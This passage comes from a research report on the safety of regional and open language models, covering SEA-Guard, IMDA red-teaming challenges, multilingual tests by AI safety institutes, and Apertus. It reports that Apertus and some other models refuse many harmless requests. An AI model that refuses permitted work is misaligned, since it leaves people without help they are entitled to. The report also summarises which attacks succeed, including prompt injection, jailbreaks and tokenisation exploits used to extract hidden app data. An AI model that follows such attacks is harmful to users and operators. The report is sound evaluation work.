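Labelling is the hardest step, since a language model often sounds certain about cases that divide people. The team has a model reason through each text ten separate times and choose one of five labels each time. Each label c has a severity score s: 0 for safe, 0.25 for safe-sensitive, 0.5 for sensitive, 0.75 for sensitive-harmful and 1 for harmful. If p(c) is the share of the ten passes that chose label c, the harmfulness of text x is the average severity:

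h(x) = Σ s(c) · p(c)

A score below 0.33 makes the text safe, a score above 0.66 makes it harmful, and anything in between is sensitive. Suppose four passes choose sensitive, three choose sensitive-harmful and three choose harmful. Then

h(x) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.725,

so the text counts as harmful, although "sensitive" was the most common single answer. A simple vote would have ignored how far the other six passes leaned towards harm.

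The researchers tested this method on their benchmark with Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B as the labeller. On cultural responses, the model scored 50.1 without the method, 70.6 with a single reasoning pass and 72.7 with ten. Most of the improvement came from the first pass, and averaging added a little. On cultural prompts, ten passes reached 82.7, higher than any finished SEA-Guard model. But the method is more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary safeguard, which is too slow to screen live conversations, and SEA-Guard is in effect a faster imitation of it.

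Automatic checks then discard prompts with the wrong label or country, or with both the wrong topic and the wrong type of request. About a million examples per language remain. The checks on country, topic and type use only the English version of each prompt, so they can't catch a bad rendering in the local language.

A last filter removes examples that are too easy to classify. In synthetic safety data, harmless prompts are often questions and harmful ones are often commands, and a model can learn that pattern instead of the meaning. The team repeatedly trained a simple classifier that uses only which words occur in a text, and deleted the examples it labelled most confidently. This cut the dataset to 870,000 examples per language with little change in SEA-Guard's performance.

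Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 samples each. They rated 79.51% as high quality and 8.24% as low quality, with the rest correctly labelled but awkwardly written. Most of the low-quality samples were in Burmese, because the generated Burmese text sometimes mixed in Thai and English. Only four of the 32 checkers were Burmese, so if each read 100 samples in their own language, at least a third of the Burmese samples were low quality.

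A small research group may not need this much data. With 200,000 examples per language, average scores were already competitive, though the team thinks smaller datasets cover rare and culturally specific cases poorly.

### Results on cultural and general tests

According to Tasawong and colleagues, SEA-Guard-12B scored 79.5 on cultural prompts and 75.2 on cultural responses, against 75.1 and 55.2 for Google's ShieldGemma 9B. Their main results table, which the comparison below uses, lists 80.0 and 74.3 for the same model, a difference too small to change any conclusion. The cultural prompt scores combine the local-topic and taboo sets, while the cultural response scores cover only the taboo set. Each average gives English and the regional languages equal weight. The general columns draw on the benchmark's general set and two safety datasets from other teams.

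| Safeguard model | Base model | Cultural prompts | Cultural responses | General prompts | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard-4B | Qwen-based SEA-LION | 79.4 | 71.6 | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| SEA-Guard-8B | Qwen-based SEA-LION | 79.5 | 72.9 | 95.7 | 92.4 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | Gemma 3 | 80.0 | 74.3 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | Qwen3 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
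| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3 | 73.1 | 66.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma 2 | 75.1 | 55.2 | 90.2 | 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | Gemma 2 | 78.0 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 83.2 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is a stronger competitor than ShieldGemma. Its 8B version matches SEA-Guard-8B on cultural responses and slightly outperforms all three SEA-Guard models on general responses. SEA-Guard's advantage is mainly on prompts, and it did well on general prompts without any training on generic safety data. The team left such data out because adding it in preliminary trials worsened performance on cultural content.

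AUPRC measures how well a model ranks texts by harm, but a working filter must use one threshold. At the default threshold, SEA-Guard-12B's results on prompts, reported in the appendices, are less impressive. It flagged 49% of the local-language taboo prompts that were not harmful, compared with 46% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 16% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Many of these false alarms are probably prompts the annotators considered sensitive. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at one threshold, SEA-Guard-12B did about the same as Llama Guard, at 46.5 against 46.6. False alarms were rare on the local-topic prompts, at about 1%.

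At the default setting, Qwen3Guard compares less well on responses. SEA-Guard-12B's F1 score on local-language taboo responses was 57.9, compared with 31.4 for Qwen3Guard, though it also raised more false alarms (8.0% against 1.7%). Anyone who deploys these models should use local examples to choose the threshold. In the benchmark study, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did best with a threshold of about 0.1 rather than the usual 0.5.

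SEA-Guard's scores also tracked human severity ratings more closely than scores from Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma did, though all of them did poorly in the middle of the scale. In one test, SEA-Guard was more robust than Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard to superficial changes meant to disguise harmful text.

A safeguard's effect also depends on how a service uses it. In the 2025 version of the benchmark paper, blocking every prompt that Llama Guard flagged raised the share of safe responses from Gemma 3 27B from 91.5% to 96.8%, but cut the share of prompts that got a real answer from 79.2% to 61.8%. Passing flagged prompts to the chat model with a warning instead produced 94.7% safe responses and real answers to 69.3% of prompts. Some of the lost answers were to harmful requests, so the loss to ordinary users is smaller than the full drop. Still, adding a warning seems a sensible default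 for a safeguard that flags half of the harmless and sensitive taboo prompts.

### Regional data or a regional base?

The best SEA-Guard model, the 12B version, builds on Gemma 3 12B as Google released it rather than on a regional model. The 4B and 8B versions build on Qwen-based SEA-LION models. This shows that a good regional safeguard doesn't require a regional base, but not that SEA-LION is a worse base, since the 12B model's larger size may explain its lead.

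Tasawong and colleagues say they chose base models that understand the region's languages well, as measured by SEA-HELM. In a footnote, they add that they also tried Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3 and a Llama-based SEA-LION with 100,000 samples, and that only the models they kept did well on the test sets. They give no scores for the others, and choosing a base by its test results makes the final scores somewhat too high. Still, Llama did not do well with or without regional training, and Gemma did well at 12B but not at 4B. Model family and size apparently mattered more than regional training.

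AI Singapore nevertheless released a Llama version. A hosting company's page, *Llama-SEA-Guard-8B-2602*, describes it as SEA-LION version 3 fine-tuned on a million examples. The trial used a tenth as many, so the released model may be better than the one the team rejected, but I found no test scores for it.

The cleanest experiment would be to train ordinary Qwen and its SEA-LION version on the same safety data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but other results from the same team help separate the two effects.

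One comparison uses chat models directly as safeguards, with instructions but no safety fine-tuning. Averaged as above, the benchmark's published scores for Gemma 3 27B are 81.5 on cultural prompts and 66.4 on cultural responses. The SEA-LION model built from it scores 81.4 and 66.3, so AI Singapore's regional training made almost no difference on this task. Both models also score higher than SEA-Guard-12B on prompts, though they are more than twice its size. SEA-Guard-12B is about 8 points better on responses, which is good evidence that it learned something from the regional safety data that a larger general model lacked.

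The strongest evidence for a regional base is a test in which the researchers instructed each model to consider the norms of the country in question. On taboo prompts in local languages, this raised SEA-LION's score by 7.3 points but lowered those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o by 2.7 and 1.5 points. The researchers conclude that the instruction helps only models that have already learned about the culture. That may be right, but they left ordinary Gemma 3 27B out of the test, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from SEA-LION's regional training or was already present in Gemma.

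Tests with images suggest the opposite. The researchers ran the models on English-language benchmarks that pair text with pictures, although SEA-Guard's safety training had used only text. Before that training, the 8B SEA-LION model scored below ordinary Qwen on six of seven measures, so regional training may have weakened its general ability somewhat. On one benchmark, SEA-Guard training raised the 8B SEA-LION model from 67.8 to 72.7 and produced a larger gain in ordinary Gemma 3 12B, a non-regional base, from 62.9 to 71.3.

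SEA-LION may have contributed most by generating training data. It produced all the prompts, including those used to train the Gemma-based version. The team didn't compare its prompts with ordinary Gemma's, so we don't know whether Gemma's prompts about Songkran or halal food would have been worse.

### Do SEA-LION models themselves answer more safely?

The 2025 version of the benchmark paper also reports how often chat models responded safely to its prompts. The models include three SEA-LION models and their exact bases, which makes this the closest available test of the claim that regional training makes a model safer in local languages. The test mixes harmful and harmless prompts and doesn't report jailbreaks separately. The table gives the percentage of safe responses in the region's languages.

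| Chat model | General | Local topics | Taboos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 72.1 | 76.4 |
| SEA-LION v3 9B, from Gemma 2 | 90.1 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| SEA-LION v3 70B, from Llama 3.1 | 94.2 | 80.9 | 90.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.2 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| SEA-LION v4 27B, from Gemma 3 | 94.3 | 83.8 | 87.4 |

Version 3 was 7 to 10 points safer than its bases on cultural prompts. Version 4 was about a point less safe than Gemma 3 on all three sets. As with general ability, regional training seems to help most when the base is weak in the region's languages, and Gemma 3 left little room for improvement.

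Gemma 3 27B judged the responses to the local-language cultural prompts, so it graded its own answers and those of closely related models. The paper also lists identical response rates, to the decimal, for three different models on every set, which looks like a copying error. Without reliable response rates, we can't tell whether the SEA-LION models became safer by answering well or by refusing more.

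### Limits of the evidence

The same five people designed SEA-Guard and the benchmark on which it does best, and they divided content into safe, sensitive and harmful in the same way for both. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard were trained on other definitions of harm. Some of SEA-Guard's lead on taboos may therefore come from sharing the benchmark's definitions rather than from better knowledge of the region. Its good results on other teams' datasets suggest that it handles general harms well, but those datasets contain little that is specific to Southeast Asia.

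Nearly all of the training data is synthetic, so SEA-Guard can mainly learn the local harms that its source models can already describe. A new slur spreading on Indonesian social media would probably be missing from the data. The benchmark can reveal such a gap only if its student annotators wrote about the missing harm.

Researchers can reuse most of the benchmark, but its three sets have different licences. The local-topic set has a permissive licence. The taboo set contains GPT-4o's answers and falls under OpenAI's terms, which may keep some companies from using it.

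Neither the benchmark nor SEA-Guard covers Khmer, Lao or the region's hundreds of smaller languages. The team could not find qualified annotators for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or East Timor. Singapore's material is in English and Tamil, which leaves out Singlish and Chinese.

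## Government safety tests of open models in many languages

Two series of government tests have used speakers of local languages to examine open models. Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, which has included a SEA-LION model twice. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) has tested a Mistral model and Google's Gemma on the same prompts in ten languages. Neither series published scores for named models, so readers cannot use the results to rank SEA-LION against Llama or Gemma. The tests are more informative about how safeguards vary between languages and how a multilingual test can mislead when another language model marks the answers.

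### Singapore's test for cultural bias

In November 2024, 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies met in Singapore to look for stereotypes in four models. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), produced with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence, mainly analyses the in-person event. The national teams were small. Japan sent six people, from two universities, a language-model research centre, the national safety institute and an industry association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

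IMDA let the participants decide which biases mattered. It started from the categories in an American benchmark, such as age, gender and religion. In online workshops, participants gave examples from their own countries and voted on which categories were most serious. Indian participants put caste first. South Korean participants added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country works against the young. The final list had four shared categories and a fifth for country-specific biases.

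Testers wrote as ordinary users would, and earned the most points for getting a biased answer with a single message. They flagged each answer they thought was biased and explained why. Annotators then accepted or rejected each flag. The table shows the share of flags they accepted.

| Type of bias | In English | In local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% |
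| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Social class and wealth | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA suggests that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English. That fits other evidence, but these figures only weakly support it. They measure how often annotators agreed with testers and leave out answers that nobody flagged, so they don't show how often the models gave biased answers. The annotators also differed between languages, with IMDA-affiliated staff marking the English answers and a native speaker from each country marking the local ones. Someone in Singapore might easily miss an insult to Okinawans that a Japanese annotator would catch. IMDA says results were worse than in English for every language except Mandarin and Hindi, but it doesn't publish the rates for each language.

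A firmer result is that 86% of the 1,335 accepted examples took only one message to produce. Stereotypes appeared in ordinary use, without any attempt to defeat the safeguards. Some flags were questionable because the tester forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspects that models may simply pick whichever group is named first.

The local testers noticed problems that an automatic filter would probably miss. One Singaporean asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and to give them suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. None of the wording was offensive, so a reader had to know the local stereotypes to see the problem. A Thai team gave a model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it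 as correct.

The four models were SEA-LION version 3 with 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B from the Canadian company Cohere, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which is not open. The organisers worked with the developers and gave each country three of the four models, chosen mainly by language support. SEA-LION was the only one that officially supported Malay, which two of the nine teams tested. The regional model therefore improved coverage, although those teams also received two models without official Malay support.

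IMDA gives no results by model, so it is unknown whether SEA-LION was less biased than the others. Even with those results, the models would be hard to compare, because the testers wrote different prompts for each one and SEA-LION was about an eighth the size of Llama. SEA-LION's listed name also ends in "base", which normally means a version without chat training, so the event may not have tested AI Singapore's post-training.

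### The same prompts in ten languages

The safety institutes took a more uniform approach. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the institutes' network ran up to February 2025. Singapore coordinated the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Union. The tests covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

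The International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. It wanted models that differed in design and in how they refuse requests, and only one of the two officially supported many languages. According to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the network also used Mistral Large in separate cybersecurity tests, so convenience may have played a part. Neither developer had built its model specifically for Swahili, Farsi or Telugu, which suited the purpose of checking whether the safeguards of general models remain effective across languages. The size of the Mistral model is unclear, because Vij and colleagues put both models at 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the open versions of Mistral Large are several times larger.

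A full set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and prompt injection, meaning attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The institutes translated the prompts by machine or by hand, and native speakers checked the translations. The Cantonese and Farsi sets had only some of the prompts.

Translation still changed some of the tests. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly lapsed into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. Some Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any errors from the first step carried over.

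Human annotators counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model is which. Every language scored above 80% with Model A and above 60% with Model B, and stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of English.

Prompt injection produced much larger gaps between languages. In Japan's own analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. South Korea's team found 127 cases in which the models' answers differed between Korean and English. In 98 of them, the attack succeeded only in Korean. French was within about a point of English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on prompt injection. English did worse on privacy, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for Model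 A and 14 points below for Model B.

Refusal rates also varied. Both models refused about 60% of the French prompts. In Mandarin, they refused 44% and 23% of the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, and 73% and 58% of a smaller set on private and sensitive information. In French, more than 80% of the answers that weren't refusals were still acceptable, so a lower refusal rate isn't necessarily worse.

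Mistral's model and Gemma both scored above 90% in French on everything except prompt injection, although one might expect Mistral's model to have an advantage in that language.

The scores for smaller languages are harder to interpret because the models often answered in a different language. One model replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and to 42% entirely in Mandarin. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Some Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were unrelated to the question. A good score in Telugu may therefore reflect safety training in English or poor ability in Telugu.

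A regional model could be useful here even if it were no safer. If it reliably answers in Malay or Tamil, a researcher can test its behaviour in that language. If a model keeps switching to English, much of the test measures its behaviour in English instead.

The study can't support a ranking of languages or models. The main results come from a single run per language, several languages had only one annotator, and the annotators applied different standards. An earlier pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes found that small differences in method can greatly affect results.

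### When a language model marks the answers

Much of the evidence on regional models depends on automated judges, including the 60-language comparison by Neuwinger and colleagues and the safe-response rates for SEA-LION. Vij and colleagues checked one such judge, an unnamed language model, against human annotators. Its verdicts differed from theirs in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including Swahili, the verdicts differed in 5% of cases or fewer. High rates of disagreement are evidently not limited to low-resource languages.

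These rates probably include disagreements about both whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. For example, French annotators agreed with the judge on acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed more often about refusals.

A low disagreement rate can hide a serious weakness, because most answers are acceptable. Japan's team published full counts for 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property. It labelled the two models 1 and 2.

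| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

For Model 2, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability in only 19 of 400 cases (under 5%), but those 19 were almost two-thirds of the model's unacceptable answers. Across both models, the judge missed 59 of 111 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. The judge ranked the two models in the same order as the annotators, but it rated only 10% of Model 1's answers and 3% of Model 2's as unacceptable, compared with the annotators' 20% and 7.5%.

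The annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The gap might be wider in a blind comparison.

The judge erred most often when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a model explained what a DNA test on a named man's hair would require and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test.

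The judge also tended to miss polite refusals that began with an explanation, as Farsi refusals often did. In Swahili, it counted more refusals than people did, so no single correction would work for every language.

This judge dates from early 2025 at the latest, and the team chose it partly for its cost, so newer models may do better. A local researcher should still have native speakers check a sample and report both the overall agreement and how many harmful answers the judge missed.

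People made mistakes as well. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. But annotators caught tests that made no sense locally. Canada's Cantonese annotator noticed that one test treated a request for a T. S. Eliot poem as copyright infringement, although his work is out of copyright in Canada.

### The 2026 challenge

In their next joint exercise, the institutes moved on to testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the exercise to July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

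Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, also tested for leaks instead of bias, but it still compared English with local languages. More than 80 testers from 14 countries took part. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined the original nine countries, adding Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino to the languages tested. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), each tester tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps in English and from translated versions of the same apps. IMDA sorted the attempts into four types and reported the share that succeeded.

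| Type of attempt | In English | In local languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting uneven understanding of languages | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting the way models split up text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Using social or cultural conventions | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

IMDA concludes that the apps were more vulnerable in local languages to most types of attempt, but the numbers are more mixed. Two types worked clearly better in local languages, one worked about equally well, and social or cultural framing worked less well.

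The rates also depend on the testers. Success rates are calculated per attempt, so one person who keeps failing lowers the average. A tester succeeded on the first try in Khmer with a question that took 58 attempts in English. Everyone faced the same seven tasks in both languages, so practice in one could help in the other. Several apps also had deliberate flaws in the surrounding software, so breaking them reveals little about the language model inside.

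Singapore's team of local testers had more success with everyday Malay than with formal Malay translated from English, so a test that uses only formal translations could make an app look safer than it is.

The published results don't show the effect of regional training, although IMDA used an almost ideal pair of models for judging it, SEA-LION version 4 27B and its base, Gemma 3 27B. The organisers assigned each country only one of the two, according to language support, and published no results by model. Even with results by model, a difference between the Thai and Korean results, say, could come from the language, the testers or the model. The SEA-LION model was also compressed, which could affect its behaviour. IMDA lists both models for the English tasks too, so it may already have data for a rough comparison in English.

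## Apertus: a fully open Swiss model aligned to a published charter

Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The Apertus team trained its models from scratch, whereas AI Singapore now builds SEA-LION on other organisations' models. The team also published the data, the code and a charter of values along with the weights, so researchers can see much more of how the models came to behave as they do. However, Apertus is easier to misuse than Qwen, and most of the safety work found on it comes from the institutions that built it.

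### What the two versions release

The first version, from September 2025, has 8 billion and 70 billion parameter models. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes pretraining them on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. The team used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages that older crawls had already collected.

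The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training data word for word. Ordinary pretraining adds up −log p for every token, but the Goldfish objective, which the team adapted, skips some of them:

−Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for all others. The model never learns to predict the skipped tokens of a passage, so it tends to diverge from the original text when it starts to repeat that passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this suppressed verbatim recall even for text the model had seen 128 times.

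CSCS (2026) dates the release of version 1.5 to 24 July 2026. According to the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team continued training the 1.0 models, the 8B on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70B on 2 trillion more. Version 1.5 also accepts images and audio, and has an optional "thinking" mode in which it writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Released material | What a safety researcher can do with it |
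|---|---|
| Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | Fine-tune the model and study its internal activity |
| Checkpoints from pretraining and from each post-training stage | Find out when a behaviour appeared |
| Lists of the training data, with scripts to prepare it | Check what the model read in a language or on a topic |
| Fine-tuning examples and preference pairs | See which refusals the model learned from |
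| Training code and settings | Repeat a stage with different data |
| The charter and the judge's instructions | Change a principle and retrain |
| Test passages planted in the pretraining data of version 1.0 | Study data poisoning and memorisation |

Apertus still has some restrictions. Anyone who downloads version 1.5 must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the team keeps the criteria for its manual harm tests private because publishing them could help people with bad intentions.

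Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on*, reports more than four million downloads but finds that weaknesses on key tasks limit the model's competitiveness. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* lists uses such as translating sensitive documents for the canton of Ticino and preparing local political news at Bajour, a news site in Basel.

### A language that other models can barely write

Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, has six distinct varieties. Version 1.0 translated German into Romansh better than comparable models did, but it struggled to keep to the right variety. Xu and colleagues addressed this with 30,000 additional training examples, 5,000 for each variety:

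1. They took Romansh text from a collection released with version 1.0 and used software to identify its variety.
2. They translated the text into German by machine.
3. During fine-tuning, they trained Apertus to translate the German back into the original Romansh.

This order means that the text Apertus learns to write is the original Romansh, while any machine-translation errors stay on the German side.

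Bilingual annotators then rated translations by four models on a scale from 0 to 100% without knowing which model had produced each one. The table shows their ratings for Sursilvan, one of the six varieties. It also includes ChrF, an automatic score that measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Model | German to Sursilvan, human rating | German to Sursilvan, ChrF | English to Swahili (Tanzania), ChrF |
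|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 77.1% | 62.2 | 47.5 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 51.8% | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 3.5% | 31.4 | 9.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Not rated | 40.9 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not rated | 45.5 | 61.8 |

EuroLLM, another fully open European model, and Ministral, a small model from Mistral, cannot write usable Sursilvan. A researcher can't test whether a model refuses harmful requests or insults people in Sursilvan unless the model can write the language, so local safety research can require a local model.

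However, the human test included no American or Chinese model. Gemma 4's automatic score is between the two failed models' scores and Apertus 1.0's, so its Sursilvan may be partly usable. The 30,000 examples are public, and fine-tuning Gemma on them would show how much of Apertus's lead comes from its pretraining. Xu and colleagues don't report trying this.

The annotators came from the Apertus team and its professional network, though the blind ratings reduce the risk of bias. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, also sees a clear improvement and says its own translation system contributed to it, according to persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026).

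Romansh is a special case because the Apertus team made a particular effort with it. In Swahili, both Gemma models are well ahead of Apertus, and Apertus 1.5 is worse than 1.0. From version 1.0 to 1.5, the Filipino score also fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and the Cyrillic Serbian score fell from 54.9 to 8.2. The Serbian drop is perhaps because the model switched to the Latin alphabet, which would count as almost entirely wrong under ChrF. On these figures, a researcher working on Swahili or Filipino would do better to start with Gemma.

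Apertus has no clear advantage over its foreign competitors in knowledge of Switzerland either. On SwitzerlandQA, which tests this knowledge, the 70B model scored 69.8%, behind Gemma 4 31B (77.8%), Qwen3.5 27B (74.3%) and Llama 3.3 70B (74.2%). The 8B model beat the similarly sized Llama 3.1 but not Qwen3.5 9B. For studying harms that depend on knowledge of Swiss politics or history rather than Romansh, a foreign model may be just as good a choice.

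### How the team trains a model on the charter

The charter sets out principles for the models' behaviour in about three pages of the appendix to the 1.0 report. In version 1.5, the team uses it in the last stage of post-training. Before that, the 8B model goes through fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and DPO. For DPO, the model generates 12 answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training favours the best answer over the worst.

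The charter stage uses a method called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO):

1. **Answer.** The model receives a prompt x and writes an answer y.
2. **Feedback.** A judge model reads the answer together with the charter and writes feedback f on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. **Reassessment.** The team adds the feedback to the prompt and has the model go through the same answer again. The model doesn't write a new answer. At each position, it gives the probabilities it would now assign to possible next tokens.
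4. **Training.** The team removes the feedback and adjusts the model so that its probabilities without the feedback move towards those it gave with the feedback.

In symbols, training reduces

Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL is zero when they are identical.

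Suppose an answer presents a disputed medical claim as settled, and the judge asks for more caution. With that feedback in its prompt, the model will give less probability to "certainly" and more to "may". Training teaches the model to make the same shift without the feedback in its prompt. DPO only uses which of two whole answers is better, while SDPO also shows where in the answer the problem lies.

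The stage took only two hours on 128 GPUs, or 256 GPU-hours. The 8B model's score for agreement with the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7. But DPO had already raised the score from 34.3 to 56.8, even though its judge scored answers only for helpfulness, so much of what the charter score measures may be general answer quality.

The 70B model was released without the charter stage because early trials damaged its mathematical ability. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the damage to inconsistent tokeniser settings between two stages. With the settings corrected, charter training raised the 70B's score by only 2.4%. Even without this stage, the 70B scores higher on charter agreement than the 8B does with it (72.2 against 66.7).

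Important parts of the process are not Swiss. The judge that interprets the charter is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The 8,354 prompts come from an English safety dataset, so any effect in German, Romansh or Swahili depends on transfer from English. The main results don't break down charter scores by language or show whether Swiss readers would interpret the charter as Qwen does.

The team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers instead of using Qwen as the judge. Self-criticism worked better on the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% for feedback from Qwen, but it lowered maths performance by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen.

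Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who disagrees with a principle in the charter can see what to change and retrain the model. A group in Kenya, for example, could write its own charter and repeat the alignment stage. This should also be possible with Llama or Qwen, since the method needs only a model's weights and a judge that can interpret the charter. Apertus adds a complete worked example, with its charter, prompts, settings and intermediate models all public.

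### Safety test results

Xu and colleagues compare both versions of Apertus with other open models. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests in English. The multilingual toxicity test measures how often a model continues a text with toxic content. BBQ is a test for social stereotypes, and the last column shows accuracy on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

| Model | HarmBench attack success | Toxic text, multilingual | Bias score (higher is better) | Hazardous knowledge |
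|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 35.2% | 4.7% | 65.2 | 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5% | 7.9% | 67.6 | 53.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 31.9% | 3.7% | 68.6 | 54.9% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1% | 7.0% | 80.5 | 56.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.0% | 7.0% | 73.2 | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6% | 3.9% | 75.3 | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2% | 6.3% | 72.0 | 57.1% |

Apertus 1.5 is harder to attack than Apertus 1.0 or the older Llama 3.3, but Qwen3.5 is much harder to attack than all three. The 8B model complied with only 1.3% of the harmful requests made directly, but jailbreaks written by people, which make up about five-sixths of the test, succeeded 31.5% of the time.

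Bias scores improved at both model sizes, but multilingual toxicity got worse, roughly doubling in the 70B model. The team used the bias test to guide its alignment work and held out the multilingual toxicity test. Held-out tests are usually a better measure of general improvement, so the bias gains may overstate it. Toxic text is still fairly rare, and Olmo and Llama have similar rates.

Jailbreaks also work well on Apertus in other languages. Besides the plain requests described earlier, Neuwinger and colleagues tested 300 requests per language inside jailbreak prompts.

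| Model | Complied with harmful jailbreak prompts | Refused harmless requests in the same format |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 31.8% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 24.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | under 0.1% | 31.1% |

Qwen and gpt-oss resist these attacks partly by refusing many harmless requests too. Gemma has the best balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Apertus 1.5 refused about a quarter of harmless requests when they came without a jailbreak, but only 8.7% when they came inside one, so the unusual format seems to make it refuse less often whether or not the request is harmful.

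### Refusing too much, and how to correct it

Apertus 1.5 often refuses requests that only look dangerous. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a set of such prompts, the 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% at the end of post-training, and the 70B model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came from DPO, so the charter is not the main cause.

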